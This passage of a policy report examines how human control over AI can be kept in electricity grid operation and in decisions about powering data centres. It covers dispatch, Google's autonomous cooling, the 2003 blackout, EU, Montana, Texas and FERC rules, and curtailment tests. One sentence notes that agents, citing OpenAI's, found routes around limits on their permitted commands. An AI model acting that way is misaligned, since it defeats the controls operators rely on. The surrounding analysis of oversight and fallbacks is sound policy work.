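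Human control has become more prominent in US-China diplomacy since November. Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing models and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command", according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that Xi told Trump in Shenzhen on 19 November that their countries should ensure AI always remains under human control. The next day Trump announced "joint guardrails" without saying what they would contain or when negotiations would start, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).

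Bessent also said that the presidents had agreed to keep a human involved in any major military operation. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks includes this understanding, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. The governments have thus started with the promise hardest to check. A declaration of large data centres would be less ambitious, but it could be checked by satellite without either government's permission.

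The US and China already disagree about chips. The US restricted remote access to advanced chips three days before the Shenzhen meeting, and China's foreign and commerce ministries objected. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University had suggested in May that discussing chip exports in separate meetings might improve the atmosphere. That is probably true, but talks on verification cannot avoid chips for long. China wants the United Nations to be the main channel for governing AI, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026), while Trump rejects what he calls "globalist regulation". A two-country arrangement may therefore be easier to reach than an international inspectorate, though it would not cover chips in other countries.

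The next session was due on 27 November, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場* in Taiwan's United Daily News, but no public account of it seems to have appeared by 4 December. Sky News Arabia's *الصين ترد على تحذير واشنطن لشركاتها قبيل قمة ميامي* reports that Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December.

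## Keeping people in charge of grid operation

Foreign inspectors have no established way to tell whether people or AI systems direct a data centre. A government has more power over its own electricity grid, because it can regulate who works in the control room and what the software there may do. But it can't require people to make every decision, since machines have made the fastest ones for decades.

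### From milliseconds to a day

A grid has to match supply and demand at every moment. When demand exceeds supply, generators slow down and the frequency of the current falls below its normal value, which is 60 hertz in North America and 50 in Europe. If the frequency falls too far, power plants disconnect to avoid damage, which worsens the shortage.

| Decision | Time available | What decides today | What people control |
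|---|---|---|---|
| Disconnecting a faulty line | About a tenth of a second | A protection relay, which opens a breaker when it measures a dangerous current | The relay's settings |
| Correcting the frequency | Seconds | Controllers on the generators, then a central signal every few seconds | How much reserve stands ready |
| Dispatch | About five minutes | Optimisation software | Limits, inputs and exceptions |
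| Handling an emergency | Minutes | Operators, with help from software | The decision itself |
| Scheduling plants for tomorrow | Hours | Software and staff | The plan, which they can review and change |

Relays act too quickly for a person to approve each action. A relay and breaker on a high-voltage line typically clear a fault within about six cycles of current, or 0.1 seconds at 60 hertz, which is less time than a person takes to react to a warning light. People therefore control a relay by choosing its settings and testing them beforehand.

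People still make some of the most serious decisions. During the Texas cold spell of February 2021, demand reached 69 gigawatts, more than the 67 gigawatts expected in an extreme winter (Kroposki, 2025, *Generative AI for Grid Operations*). Power plants were failing in the cold, and the frequency stayed below 59.4 hertz for more than four minutes. If it had stayed that low for nine minutes, many more plants would have disconnected. Operators at ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, ordered utilities to cut off customers, and the frequency recovered just before it reached the level at which relays would have started cutting customers off automatically.

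### 288 decisions a day

Dispatch falls between these extremes. Every five minutes, software looks for the cheapest way to meet demand:

minimise Σ *c*ᵢ*p*ᵢ, subject to Σ *p*ᵢ = demand

Here *p*ᵢ is the output of plant *i* and *c*ᵢ is its cost per megawatt-hour. The software also has to keep every plant and power line within its limits.

Suppose a city needs 900 megawatts. A distant plant can supply up to 600 at $20 per megawatt-hour, but the line from it carries only 500, and a plant in the city charges $50. The software schedules 500 megawatts from the distant plant and 400 from the local one. If a storm is approaching, an operator might decide that extra safety is worth the money and lower the line's limit to 400 megawatts. The software then recalculates and moves 100 megawatts to the local plant, which costs another $3,000 an hour.

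If the law instead required an operator to approve each dispatch result, her approval would be a formality, like the night manager's. Five-minute dispatch produces 288 results a day, or 144 in a twelve-hour shift. On a grid with 500 plants, an operator who did nothing else would have 0.6 seconds to check each plant.

She does have time for exceptions. If the software flagged 2 per cent of its results, for example because a plant's output changed unusually fast, she would have about three to examine per shift. But demand keeps changing while she thinks. If it rises by 1,200 megawatts an hour on a winter morning and the plants keep following their old instructions, the shortfall grows by 100 megawatts every five minutes. A fast reserve of 500 megawatts could cover it for 25 minutes. The designers of the exception process have to work out this deadline and decide what happens if she misses it.

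### Fixed rules, learned models and agents

A relay follows a fixed rule, such as opening a breaker when the current exceeds a set level for a set time. Dispatch software is more complicated, but people wrote its goal and limits, and the same inputs normally produce the same output. Engineers can examine both the relay's rule and the software in advance.

A learned model gets its behaviour from data. If it forecasts demand from ten years of records, nobody can tell by inspecting it what it will predict in a kind of storm that the records don't contain. It can also become less accurate as the grid changes. Large language models, which generate text, can give different answers to the same question because their developers usually build in some randomness, according to CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025). CISA, the US cybersecurity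 agency, and eight other agencies, from seven countries in all, wrote this guidance for operational technology, the computers that run physical equipment.

AI agents choose their own steps. An agent told to relieve an overloaded line might lower a power plant's output, discharge a battery or reroute the current through other lines, and engineers can't test every possible sequence beforehand.

These systems therefore need different kinds of oversight. People can approve a fixed rule once and test it periodically. With a learned model, they can cap its outputs and keep comparing its predictions with what happened. For an agent, the commands its account can send matter most. If it can read every sensor but can only charge and discharge three batteries, a bad plan will do limited damage. That limit fails if the agent finds another route, as OpenAI's agents did. CISA recommends sending data out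 of the control network for AI to analyse, without giving the AI a permanent connection back in.

### What AI does in control rooms now

In most of the named projects from 2025 and 2026, AI advises operators. ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025) describes tools that give operators real-time recommendations, as well as more accurate forecasts. Santee Cooper, a South Carolina utility, is working with Google on AI forecasting, according to Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector*.

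More ambitious tools are still in research. The Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL) and Amazon's cloud company are testing AI aids in a laboratory control centre, according to AZoM's *PNNL Utilizes Neuro-Symbolic AI to Manage Rapid Data Center Loads*. The tools combine machine learning with explicit knowledge of physics, partly because language models make things up. They could, for example, help operators decide where to shut off power during a wildfire. POWER's *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* reports that in July 2026 the US Energy Department funded a "Scalable Agentic Grid Engine" for local distribution grids, which the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) will develop. The name suggests software that takes actions itself, but the award does not show that any grid is using it.

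In some places, AI already does more than advise. RAND's *AI and the Future of the U.S. Electric Grid* says unnamed grid operators in the US and elsewhere have started using AI to monitor transmission lines and isolate faults. Isolating a fault changes the grid, so it matters whether a person or the software gives the command.

Even a model that only gives advice can determine which power plants run if its forecasts go straight into scheduling software. Suppose it underestimates tomorrow evening's demand by 500 megawatts and nobody reviews the number. The software leaves off a plant that needs eight hours to start. When an operator notices the shortage at four in the afternoon, it is too late to start that plant for the evening. Regulators should therefore check whether a model's output goes to a person or to another program, as well as what the model is for.

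RAND researchers found another problem in thousands of simulations of a power grid. As more of the simulated grid operators used AI, the whole grid began to perform worse. Operators with AI chose from a much wider range of actions, and those without it struggled to understand and respond to their neighbours' unexpected moves. The result comes from a working paper and has not been tested on a real grid. But it suggests that a control room that keeps people in charge can still lose some control because of neighbouring operators' automation. Neighbouring operators could reduce the risk by agreeing limits on how quickly their AI systems may change the power flows between them.

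### Four ways to divide the work

| Arrangement | Who makes the actual decision | Where it fits | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice only | The operator, if she has the time and information to disagree | Emergencies that last minutes, plans for tomorrow | She may accept the advice out of habit |
| Action within limits | The AI, inside boundaries that people set | Dispatch, cooling, charging batteries | The boundaries may not suit unusual conditions |
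| Action with a veto | The AI, unless someone objects in time | Infrequent actions that people can reverse | Silence counts as consent even if nobody is watching |
| Return to manual operation | People, usually helped by older automation | Failure of the AI, or an attack on it | Staff need practice and working equipment |

A control room can combine these arrangements. An AI system might charge batteries within limits, change a plant's output if no operator objects within two minutes, and only recommend cutting off customers. The veto is the easiest of the four to misuse. An operator who spends three minutes on the telephone may miss her chance to object. Actions that are hard to undo should therefore require the operator's explicit approval.

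Limits on the AI work best when it can't change them. A separate, simpler controller can check each command and reject any that breaks the limits. Someone also has to review the limits, because one that was safe in spring may be dangerous in a heatwave.

"Manual operation" usually means that the older automation takes over while people make the larger decisions. People rarely work without computers, but if the control network itself has failed, crews may have to operate breakers by hand, which Tao's advice to keep switches physical would allow. Many substations have no staff on site. If ten crews had to visit 40 substations and each visit took 45 minutes including travel, the work would take three hours. That is too slow for a sudden emergency, though physical switches are still useful in a long one.

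### Google's cooling system

The best-documented case of this kind of delegation comes from a data centre. In 2016 Google and DeepMind, its AI laboratory, introduced an AI system that recommended settings for fans, ventilation and other cooling equipment, and managers decided whether to follow them. In August 2018 Google revealed that a new version had been controlling the cooling directly at several sites for some months. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) explains how it worked.

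1. Every five minutes, the AI in Google's cloud received readings from thousands of sensors.
2. Neural networks predicted how different combinations of actions would affect energy use and temperature.
3. The AI discarded actions in which it had little confidence and those that broke safety limits set by the operators. From the rest, it chose the actions that would use the least energy.
4. The data centre's own control system checked the chosen actions against a separate set of limits before carrying them out.

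The confidence estimate and the double check were two of eight safeguards. The others were constant communication between the cloud and the site, continuous monitoring, an automatic switch to a neutral state if the AI broke a limit, a gradual handover to avoid sudden changes, ordinary control rules as a backup, and a human override. Operators could use the override at any time to switch from AI control to the ordinary rules.

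The energy savings grew from 12 per cent to about 30 per cent in nine months. Google had kept the AI within a narrow operating range, giving up some savings for safety. MIT Technology Review's *Google just gave control over data center cooling to an AI* (2018) reports that the earlier system, which kept people between the AI and the cooling equipment, had saved around 40 per cent of cooling energy. The two figures may not be comparable.

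Google's operators kept formal authority and had an easy way to intervene, while the AI made decisions 288 times a day. A grid regulator could copy much of this design, especially the local check, which doesn't depend on the AI in the cloud being right. However, the account comes from Google, and Gamble and Gao don't report how often operators took over, or whether they could still have managed the cooling if the ordinary rules had failed too. Mistakes in cooling are also less serious than mistakes on a grid, because a building takes time to heat up and the damage stays on one site.

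The operators had asked for the change because carrying out the AI's recommendations took too much effort and supervision. This is a small example, with a good reason behind it, of the gradual loss of control that Kulveit and colleagues describe. The limits on the AI and the operators' ability to exit AI control stayed in place. A company that also removed those because nobody had used them for a year would give up much more control.

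### The blackout of 2003

Operators can't make good use of an exit if they don't know that they need it. On 14 August 2003, at about 2.14 pm, a software fault disabled the alarms in the control room of FirstEnergy, an Ohio utility. The screens still seemed to work, so the operators didn't notice. Between 3.05 and 3.42, three high-voltage lines sagged into trees and disconnected without setting off an alarm. People at other companies phoned to report trouble, but the operators saw nothing on their own system to confirm it. Just after 4.05, a relay on a fourth line responded to an overload as if it were a fault and disconnected the line. Within about eight minutes the blackout had spread across parts of eight US states and Ontario, and about 50 million people lost power.

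The joint US-Canadian task force that investigated the blackout concluded that operators might have prevented it by cutting 1,500 megawatts of demand around Cleveland and Akron before the fourth line failed. FirstEnergy's operators had the authority to do this, and almost two hours passed between the alarm failure and the collapse. They didn't act because their software failed to show them the danger. A rule requiring human approval of automated actions would not have helped, because there was no automated action to approve.

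FirstEnergy's computer staff knew that the servers had failed and restarted them, but didn't check with the operators that the alarms were working again. This explains why the task force, as the federal regulator FERC recounts, wanted training in how to "recognize and respond to abnormal automation system activity" for IT support staff and supervisors as well as operators.

After the blackout, PNNL led a programme to install precise sensors across the grid, which let operators see much more. Operators now risk having more information than they can handle. Kroposki's slides show that even ordinary weather can set off many alarms, and a working group of CIGRE, an international association of grid engineers, lists data overload and mental strain on operators among the problems that AI might relieve.

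Suppose a storm sets off 10,000 alarms, 20 of them important. An operator who spent five seconds on each would need 14 hours to read them all. An AI filter that keeps 95 per cent of the important alarms and removes 99 per cent of the others would show her about 120, which she could read in ten minutes. On average, it would also hide one of the 20 important alarms, and she wouldn't know which.

The filter is still worth having, but it needs safeguards against a failure like the one in 2003. Certain alarms, such as the loss of a high-voltage line, should bypass it, and operators should be able to open the list of hidden alarms. A separate device could also send a test alarm every minute and make a noise if the alarm didn't appear on the screen. Such a device would have alerted FirstEnergy's operators to the alarm failure before they lost the first of the three lines.

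### The certified operator

In North America, the law already requires people in the main control rooms. NERC's *Operating Personnel Credentials*, a binding reliability standard, requires the organisations that run the high-voltage grid to staff real-time positions with operators who hold the right NERC certificate. Trainees may work only under the direct supervision of a certified operator, who has "ultimate responsibility" for the work. The drafters did not believe any trainee should be left in control of the grid, according to NERC (2010). Alberta plans to apply its own version in July 2029 at the earliest, according to AESO's *Operating Personnel Credentials*.

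A company therefore can't replace its certified operators with an AI system. But the standard mainly governs who holds the position, not how much of the judgement must be theirs. An operator who accepted every recommendation without reading it could still satisfy the certification rule. Checking whether operators make the decisions themselves would take other evidence, such as tests and records.

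The standard also applies only to organisations that run the high-voltage grid. It doesn't require certified operators at a local distribution utility that has no such role, yet EPRI's agentic engine is meant for distribution grids. Regulators who want a qualified person in charge of such agents will probably need a separate rule, which in the US would mostly be up to the states.

### Europe's human oversight article

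The EU's AI Act classifies AI systems as high-risk if they are meant to serve as safety components in the supply of electricity. Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. They must be able to understand its limits, watch for automation bias, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. Article 26 requires the company using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. After a postponement, these duties apply from December 2027.

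The Act does not require a person to approve every decision, so it could allow an AI system to dispatch power plants within limits. It also does not cover systems that only follow rules written by people, such as a traditional relay.

The EU AI Act's weak point here is the term "safety component". The Act's preamble says these components protect infrastructure or people but aren't necessary for the infrastructure to function. An AI system that detects overheating in a transformer would probably qualify. An AI system that runs dispatch might not, because the grid can't function without dispatch. The more central a system is to running the grid, the easier it could be to argue that Article 14 doesn't apply. EU guidance or a court could close this gap, and legislators elsewhere can avoid it by naming the functions covered, such as dispatch, switching and cutting off customers.

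### Montana's missing clause

Montana came close to a much more direct rule. As introduced in January 2025, the Montana Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 212* (2025) covered critical infrastructure that an AI system controls in whole or in part. It would have required the company using the system to be able to disable the AI's control and "revert to human control within a reasonable amount of time". The company would also have had to test a fallback plan and review it every year.

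Legislators did not enact that clause. The bill's sponsor, Daniel Zolnikov, requested an amendment that replaced the shutdown capability with a risk management policy, and the governor signed the amended bill in April 2025. Montana Free Press' *2025 Capitol Tracker* (2025) still lists the bill under a title about "requiring shutdowns of AI controlled critical infrastructure", which may be why some people think the clause survived.

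The Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025) requires little of companies. A company must write a "reasonable" policy that considers a recognised framework for managing AI risks, but only after putting its AI system into use. The Act sets no deadline and doesn't require a test. It covers only AI that makes, or is a substantial factor in making, a "consequential decision", which it doesn't define. It also exempts software that gives recommendations in ordinary language, if the software is subject to a policy against producing unlawful content. An AI assistant that tells an operator which line to disconnect could therefore be exempt.

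The Act could make a stricter rule harder to adopt. It allows Montana's state and local authorities to restrict the use of computing only when they can show a compelling public interest. The original bill listed the ability to return infrastructure to human control as such an interest, but the final version lists the existence of a risk management policy instead. The list is not exhaustive, so an agency could still argue that requiring a manual fallback serves a compelling public interest.

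The original clause didn't define "human control", so read literally it might have required people to do the work of relays. A better clause would set a time limit for each function, allow older automation as the fallback, and require the operator to show once a year that the fallback works.

### Official guidance

CISA's guidance is more detailed than any of these laws, but it is voluntary. It advises operators to limit AI's active control of equipment when no person is involved, because problems can escalate before anyone notices them. It says language models "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions. It also recommends that every process using AI be able to fall back to traditional automation or manual operation, and that companies decide in advance how poorly the AI may perform before the fallback takes over.

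The guidance also tells operators to ask suppliers where their products contain AI, whether those products work without an internet connection, and how to turn the AI features off. A utility is unlikely to get these answers after signing the contract, so a regulator could make them a condition of purchase. Logs should identify the AI separately from human users and other machines, so that investigators can tell which one sent a command.

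### Lost skills and prevented errors

Automation can erode the skills staff need to take over when it fails. CISA warns that staff who rely heavily on AI may lose the ability to run equipment without it, and may overlook dangers that the AI misses. Utility Dive reports that New York's audit of how utilities use AI also warned of a "growing dependency".

Human operators also make mistakes, and software can examine far more scenarios than they can. Hendrik Hamann of Brookhaven National Laboratory told a government conference in July 2026 that grid operators evaluate only a handful of what may be billions of plausible scenarios, according to POWER. If an AI system finds a dangerous scenario the night before it could happen, operators can choose how to respond to a risk they would otherwise have missed.

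A rough calculation compares the two effects. Five-minute dispatch produces about 105,000 decisions a year. If people working by hand made a serious error in one decision in 1,000, and software in one in 100,000, people would make about 105 errors a year and software about one. Suppose the software also fails completely for one day a year. A crew in good practice would make 0.3 errors that day, on average. A crew that had forgotten how to do the work might make an error in one decision in 50, or about six that day.

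On these assumptions, automation leads to far fewer errors even with the unpractised crew, about seven a year instead of 105. But six of those seven matter more than six errors spread over the year, because they all fall on the day the software fails, and it is most likely to fail when a storm or an attack has already damaged the grid. Regular practice would prevent most of them at a small fraction of the cost of manual dispatch all year.

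North American rules already provide a basis for training operators to work without AI. In 2010 FERC approved standards that required grid organisations to train their system operators, verify that each could perform their assigned tasks, and give them all emergency training. Regulators could add AI failures to the emergency exercises. In some exercises the AI would stop working, and in others it would keep giving plausible but wrong advice, which is harder to handle because the operator first has to notice the error. The operator would then have to run the simulated grid without the AI until the end of the shift.

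## Deciding who gets electricity

A control room operator works with the power plants, lines and customers that other people approved months or years earlier. Those people decide which data centres may connect, what the centres pay and who loses supply first in a shortage. They have weeks or months to make most of these decisions, so requiring human judgement is much more realistic here than in dispatch.

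### From application to curtailment

A developer who wants 1,000 megawatts for a new site applies for a connection and joins a queue. Engineers simulate the grid with the site added to find which lines and substations it would overload. The developer also needs permits and a supply contract, and has to accept rules about when the site must use less electricity.

| Decision | Who makes it in the United States | What AI can do |
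|---|---|---|
| Connection | The utility or grid operator, after a study | Check applications and run simulations |
| Tariff (prices and conditions) | FERC approves it for transmission, the state for retail customers | Forecast demand and costs |
| Permits | Local government for land, usually a state agency for air and water | Draft and sort applications |
| Long-term supply | Buyers and sellers, sometimes in an auction that the grid operator runs | Forecast prices and place bids |
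| Curtailment | The grid operator decides how much, the utility which customers, the data centre which jobs | Choose the jobs and slow them down |

Texas is an exception, because its main grid is largely outside FERC's authority.

The order of the queue is a policy choice. Kneese and Strubell (2025), in *A Holistic Framework for Measuring and Reporting AI's Impacts*, note that FERC has let grid operators move from "first-come first-served" to "first-ready first-served". They also suggest fast-tracking projects that benefit the local community, for example by using less power at peak times. Someone then has to decide how much each benefit counts. If an AI system scores the applications, officials keep control of the queue only if they make that decision themselves and can explain why one project overtook another.

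Demand forecasts need even closer review, because they can commit customers to paying for many years. PJM's July 2026 auction to secure enough power plants for 2028–29 fell 6,831 megawatts short. PJM then proposed a one-time purchase of up to that amount, with commitments of up to 15 years and an average price of at most $555 per megawatt per day, according to National Law Review's *FERC Suspends PJM’s Reliability Backstop Auction* (2026). At that price, the full amount would cost $1.4 billion a year. If the forecast was 683 megawatts too high, a tenth of the shortfall, customers would pay $138 million a year for plants they did not need. FERC has suspended the purchase until 28 February 2027, mainly over how to divide the cost.

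Demand from data centres is hard to forecast because developers change their plans. Kneese and Strubell cite Microsoft, which paused parts of projects in Wisconsin and Ohio, and warn that utilities can end up building equipment that nobody uses. If a utility commission approved a 15-year commitment based on an AI forecast with untested assumptions, it would in effect be leaving the decision to the model. The commission could ask for the same forecast with half the planned data centres removed, to see how much the forecast depends on them.

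### What a hundred hours cost

A site that agrees to curtailment can often connect sooner, because the grid doesn't have to supply it during the hours of the year when the grid is most strained. A 1,000-megawatt site running continuously at full power uses 8.76 million megawatt-hours a year (1,000 megawatts × 8,760 hours). Cutting it off completely for 100 hours reduces that by 100,000 megawatt-hours, or about 1.1 per cent.

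The lost computing is worth much more than the electricity. At 1.53 kilowatts per H100 chip, including cooling, the site runs about 650,000 chips. At $2 per chip-hour, 100 hours of computing is worth about $130 million, while the electricity would cost $5 million at $50 per megawatt-hour. A discount on the electricity bill will persuade few companies to accept curtailment. An earlier grid connection might, because the chips would bring in about $11 billion in a year even with the 100 hours off. Public authorities have the most bargaining power before they connect a site, so they should settle the curtailment terms then.

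*Turning AI Data Centers into Grid-Interactive Assets* (Colangelo, Coskun and colleagues, 2025) summarises a widely cited Duke University estimate that the US grid could absorb up to 100 gigawatts of new data centres, without extensive new power plants or lines, if they cut their use by roughly 25 per cent for up to 200 hours a year. For the 1,000-megawatt site, that would be a cut of up to 50,000 megawatt-hours a year, half as much as in the example above. The 100 gigawatts is a national total, so the line to a particular site may still be full. The estimate also assumes that data centres cut their use when the grid needs it, and a field test in Phoenix examined whether they can.

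### The Phoenix field test

Emerald AI, a company that sells software for this purpose, ran the test with Oracle, Nvidia, the utility Salt River Project and the research institute EPRI. They used 256 Nvidia A100 chips in a commercial data centre. Two local utilities helped set the target, which was to cut power use by 25 per cent for three hours at peak demand, with 15 minutes to ramp down and no surge afterwards.

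Before the test, the company measured how each job slowed down with less power. It also put each job into one of four tiers, with advice from its industry partners.

| Tier | Largest permitted slowdown, averaged over 3–6 hours |
|---|---|
| Flex 0 | None |
| Flex 1 | 10 per cent |
| Flex 2 | 25 per cent |
| Flex 3 | 50 per cent |

During an event, the software predicted the effects of different plans and chose one. It could limit the chips' power, pause a job or give it fewer chips. It met the target on 1 and 3 May 2025. Colangelo and colleagues also report that in 33 experiments, with 212 jobs in total, the software always made the required cut in power use and never slowed a job by more than its tier allowed.

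So people decided how much each kind of job could lose, and the software decided which jobs gave way within those limits. The tiers mattered a great deal. In one mix of work, 14 of the 32 servers ran Flex 0 jobs, 4 ran Flex 2 and 14 ran Flex 3. If power falls in proportion to speed, the largest cut that the tiers allow is

(14 × 50% + 4 × 25%) ÷ 32 = 25%

That is exactly the target, although limiting a chip's power often slows it by less than this, so there is some margin. If the company had moved a few more servers into Flex 0, the software might have had to miss the target or break a promise to a user.

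Engineers also chose between a "greedy" method, which slowed the most flexible jobs first and affected fewer of them, and a "fair" method, which spread the slowdown across all the jobs that could take it. That choice would matter to paying customers, but the Phoenix jobs were test work on openly available models, so no urgent work depended on them. In a commercial data centre, most customers would probably claim Flex 0 unless a lower tier was cheaper. The test was also very small, with the chips drawing at most about 100 kilowatts, a ten-thousandth of the power of the 1,000-megawatt site. The figures come from the company that sells the software.

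A later, harder test in London used 96 newer chips drawing 130 kilowatts. The British grid company National Grid and EPRI sent 22 requests over five days, some without warning. *Power-Flexible AI Data Centers* (Williams, Colangelo and colleagues, 2026) reports a cut of about 30 per cent within 40 seconds, and cuts of 10 to 40 per cent lasting two to ten hours. The software took the priorities from the cluster's existing job scheduler, but priorities that decide which job starts first may be wrong for a power shortage. A hospital might give overnight image analysis a low priority because it can start any time before 3 am, but a doctor still needs the results by morning.

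Nobody can weigh up hundreds of jobs in forty seconds. As with a relay, people have to control the software beforehand, by approving the priorities, and check after each event which jobs it slowed.

Software can also move work to another region. In a separate trial during a winter peak, Williams and colleagues shifted 10 per cent of live requests from a group of AI chips in Virginia to Illinois. This eases the load on Virginia's grid, but the Illinois grid has to supply the extra power, so an authority that relies on such shifts should find out where the work goes.

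### Texas Senate Bill 6

Texas has gone furthest in making curtailment compulsory. Under Senate Bill 6, signed in June 2025, large non-critical users must accept power cuts during "firm load shed", when the grid operator orders utilities to disconnect customers whose supply is normally guaranteed. Butler Snow's *Texas Legislature Adopts New Law Regarding Large Load Interconnection and Operation* says this applies to users on high-voltage transmission lines who connected after 31 December 2025. Utilities must install any equipment needed to make the cuts, according to the law firm Pillsbury. Utility Dive reports that a separate voluntary programme would pay sites of 75 megawatts or more to use less electricity or switch to backup generators when utilities ask.

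Inside Climate News' *Texas Grid Operators and Regulators Iron Out New Rules for Data Centers* notes that the press called the authority to disconnect data centres a "kill switch". The law is meant to protect the grid's reliability, and any control over AI is a side effect. It lets people intervene where they otherwise could not, but only during an electricity shortage, regardless of what the computers are doing, and a site with its own generators can keep computing.

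To shorten the queue, Senate Bill 6 also requires developers to pay $100,000 towards the connection study and to disclose whether they are considering similar projects elsewhere in Texas that might replace the proposed one. The fee is too small to deter many speculative applications for very large sites, since the chips for a 1,000-megawatt site would cost about $26 billion at $40,000 each. The disclosure is more useful because it helps planners avoid counting the same demand twice.

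### The Texas pause

By August 2026 the Texas queue held more than 1,800 projects, most of them data centres, with a potential demand of over 474 gigawatts, about five times the state's record peak. On 3 August Governor Abbott told regulators and ERCOT to stop approving data centre connections until an audit was finished (Webb, 2026, *Texas data center approval halt scrambles grid plans*). The same day, ERCOT suspended its first group study of large users and stopped letting data centres and cryptocurrency mines of 75 megawatts or more switch on. On 21 September Abbott also stopped environmental permits for data centres.

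The permit pause ended in mid-November, but National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads* found no public sign by 28 November that the grid pause had ended. ERCOT's audit is due on 10 December, and the state's utility commission plans to discuss it a week later. Abbott lost the November election to Gina Hinojosa, who promised during the campaign to keep approvals paused until legislators pass new laws, according to La Nación's *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers*.

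The pause shows that an elected official can stop new connections within a day. It does not affect data centres already running, and it was meant to protect the grid, water supplies and neighbourhoods. FOX 26 Houston's *Gov. Abbott orders pause for all data centers* lists what developers had to disclose, including ownership, power sources and emergency coordination. The list does not include which decisions the site leaves to software, a question Texas could easily have added.

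How ERCOT sorts the queue may have more lasting effects than the pause. In September, ERCOT provisionally put 204 projects totalling 66.4 gigawatts in its top category and excluded 373 projects totalling 302.2 gigawatts from the first group study. Developers of excluded projects need to know which rule excluded them and whom to ask for a review, regardless of whether an engineer or a program applied the rule.

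### What became of the federal rulemaking

In October 2025 the US energy secretary asked FERC, the federal energy regulator, to consider a national rule on connecting users of more than 20 megawatts to the grid, according to POWER's *FERC Sets June Deadline to Rewrite Large-Load Grid Rules* (2026). On 18 June 2026 FERC instead ordered the six regional grid operators under its authority to justify their own rules or propose new ones. Foley & Lardner's *FERC Issues Six Tailored “Show Cause” Orders to Accelerate Large Load Interconnection* (2026) notes that the orders did not themselves change any tariff. FERC's chairman argued that separate orders would be faster, and FERC left the national proceeding open, according to McGuireWoods' *FERC Issues Section 206 Show Cause Orders Directing All Six RTOs/ISOs* (2026).

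All six operators have now filed proposals. *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC* (Howland, 2026) reports that PJM wants to study new data centres and new power plants together in a single one-year review. PJM would also offer earlier connections to customers who accept curtailment and show that they can reduce their use within five minutes. A first failure to do so would suspend the service for 120 days and a second would end it, according to Holland & Knight's *RTOs/ISOs Answer FERC's Large-Load Orders* (2026). New England's operator would instead require customers who want guaranteed supply to bring new generation with them.

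FERC listed five subjects for reform, including cost sharing, on-site generation and services for flexible users. None concerns who or what directs the computing. PJM's five-minute rule could reduce human control inside data centres. Ten minutes was already too short for the night manager. Most sites will let software choose when they have only five minutes and face a penalty for failure. FERC could require each customer to name the person who approved the software's priorities, which would not slow the response.

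The federal process has also shown that authority is divided. PJM had separately proposed to curtail large new users first if they did not bring matching generation. On 9 October FERC rejected most of that plan because it intruded on the states' authority and might be discriminatory (Howland, 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan*). FERC commissioner David Rosner agrees that data centres without critical functions should lose power before ordinary customers, but says the states must write that rule (FOX 32 Chicago, *Feds reject parts of plan aimed at protecting Chicago electricity customers*). PJM covers many states, so its operators could face a different order of curtailment in each state, or have no set order at all.

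### The moratorium bill

The Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act of March 2026 is the only one of these four measures aimed at AI itself. It would ban building or upgrading AI data centres across the United States until Congress passed a law expressly ending the ban. According to *Section by Section*, a summary of the bill, the ban covers sites that develop or run AI models "at scale", and sites above 20 megawatts with liquid cooling or high-performance servers.

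The later law would have to require government approval of AI products before release. It would also have to prevent job losses from AI, share the industry's wealth, keep data centres from raising electricity bills and let communities reject them. The bill itself would ban exports of advanced chips to countries without comparable protections.

This would give people control over how fast computing power grows, and the approval requirement could later give them some control over what runs on it. Until then, an AI agent in an existing data centre could keep running as before. The conditions also make the moratorium hard to end, because legislators who agreed on a safety review might still disagree for years about how to share the industry's wealth. A law aimed mainly at human control could make the safety review the only condition and leave electricity bills to the utility commissions.

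Critics can also object that a ban would drive construction abroad. The export ban would partly address this, but it would not stop countries that make their own chips. Local bans have the same problem on a smaller scale, because a developer can apply in the next county. For example, the board of Loudoun County, Virginia, voted in September 2026 to pause new applications, according to a headline carried by DCD's *Abbott halts new Texas data center permits pending ERCOT audit*.

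### Sites that generate their own power

A developer can also avoid the queue by building a power plant next to the data centre. This eases pressure on the grid and can protect other customers from paying for new lines. In its AI policy framework of 20 March 2026, the White House asked Congress to speed up federal permits for AI infrastructure, especially on-site generation, according to SiliconANGLE's *White House releases AI policy framework focused on state regulations, power generation* (2026).

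On-site generation also removes one way for public authorities to control a data centre. A utility cannot disconnect a site that has no grid connection, and a grid operator cannot curtail it. The Texas grid pause would not stop such a site, but the pause on environmental permits could, because gas generators normally need an air permit. After that pause ended, Texas gave SpaceX an air permit for a $24 billion data centre project, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause*. The moratorium bill would also cover self-powered sites, since it restricts construction regardless of where the electricity comes from.

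Many sites will combine their own generators with a grid connection, which gives regulators more options. Under Senate Bill 6, the Texas commission may require such sites to use less electricity when the grid is short of power, and may require the power plant to make its output available to others. But Pillsbury notes that an agreement takes effect automatically if the commission does not respond in time, so a small staff with a long queue could approve a site by missing the deadline.

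PJM's proposal would change how much sites with their own generators pay for the grid. A site that uses 300 megawatts and generates 250 might now pay grid charges on only the remaining 50. Under the proposal, it could subtract at most 50 megawatts of its own generation, so it would pay on 250. That is fairer to other customers if the grid has to be ready to replace the site's generators, but it would not give anyone the power to stop the site.

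A state that wants to keep that power could, for example, make the generators' permit conditional on a manual fuel shutoff that the fire service can reach and a named person on duty who is authorised to use it. The AI Now Institute's *Enact Enforceable Conditions on Data Center Development on Federal Land and Waters* goes much further for federal land. If Congress will not ban data centres there, the institute wants them publicly owned, subject to state utility reviews and without diesel backup. Public ownership would give a public body formal authority, but that body could still leave the daily decisions to software.

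### Priority or price

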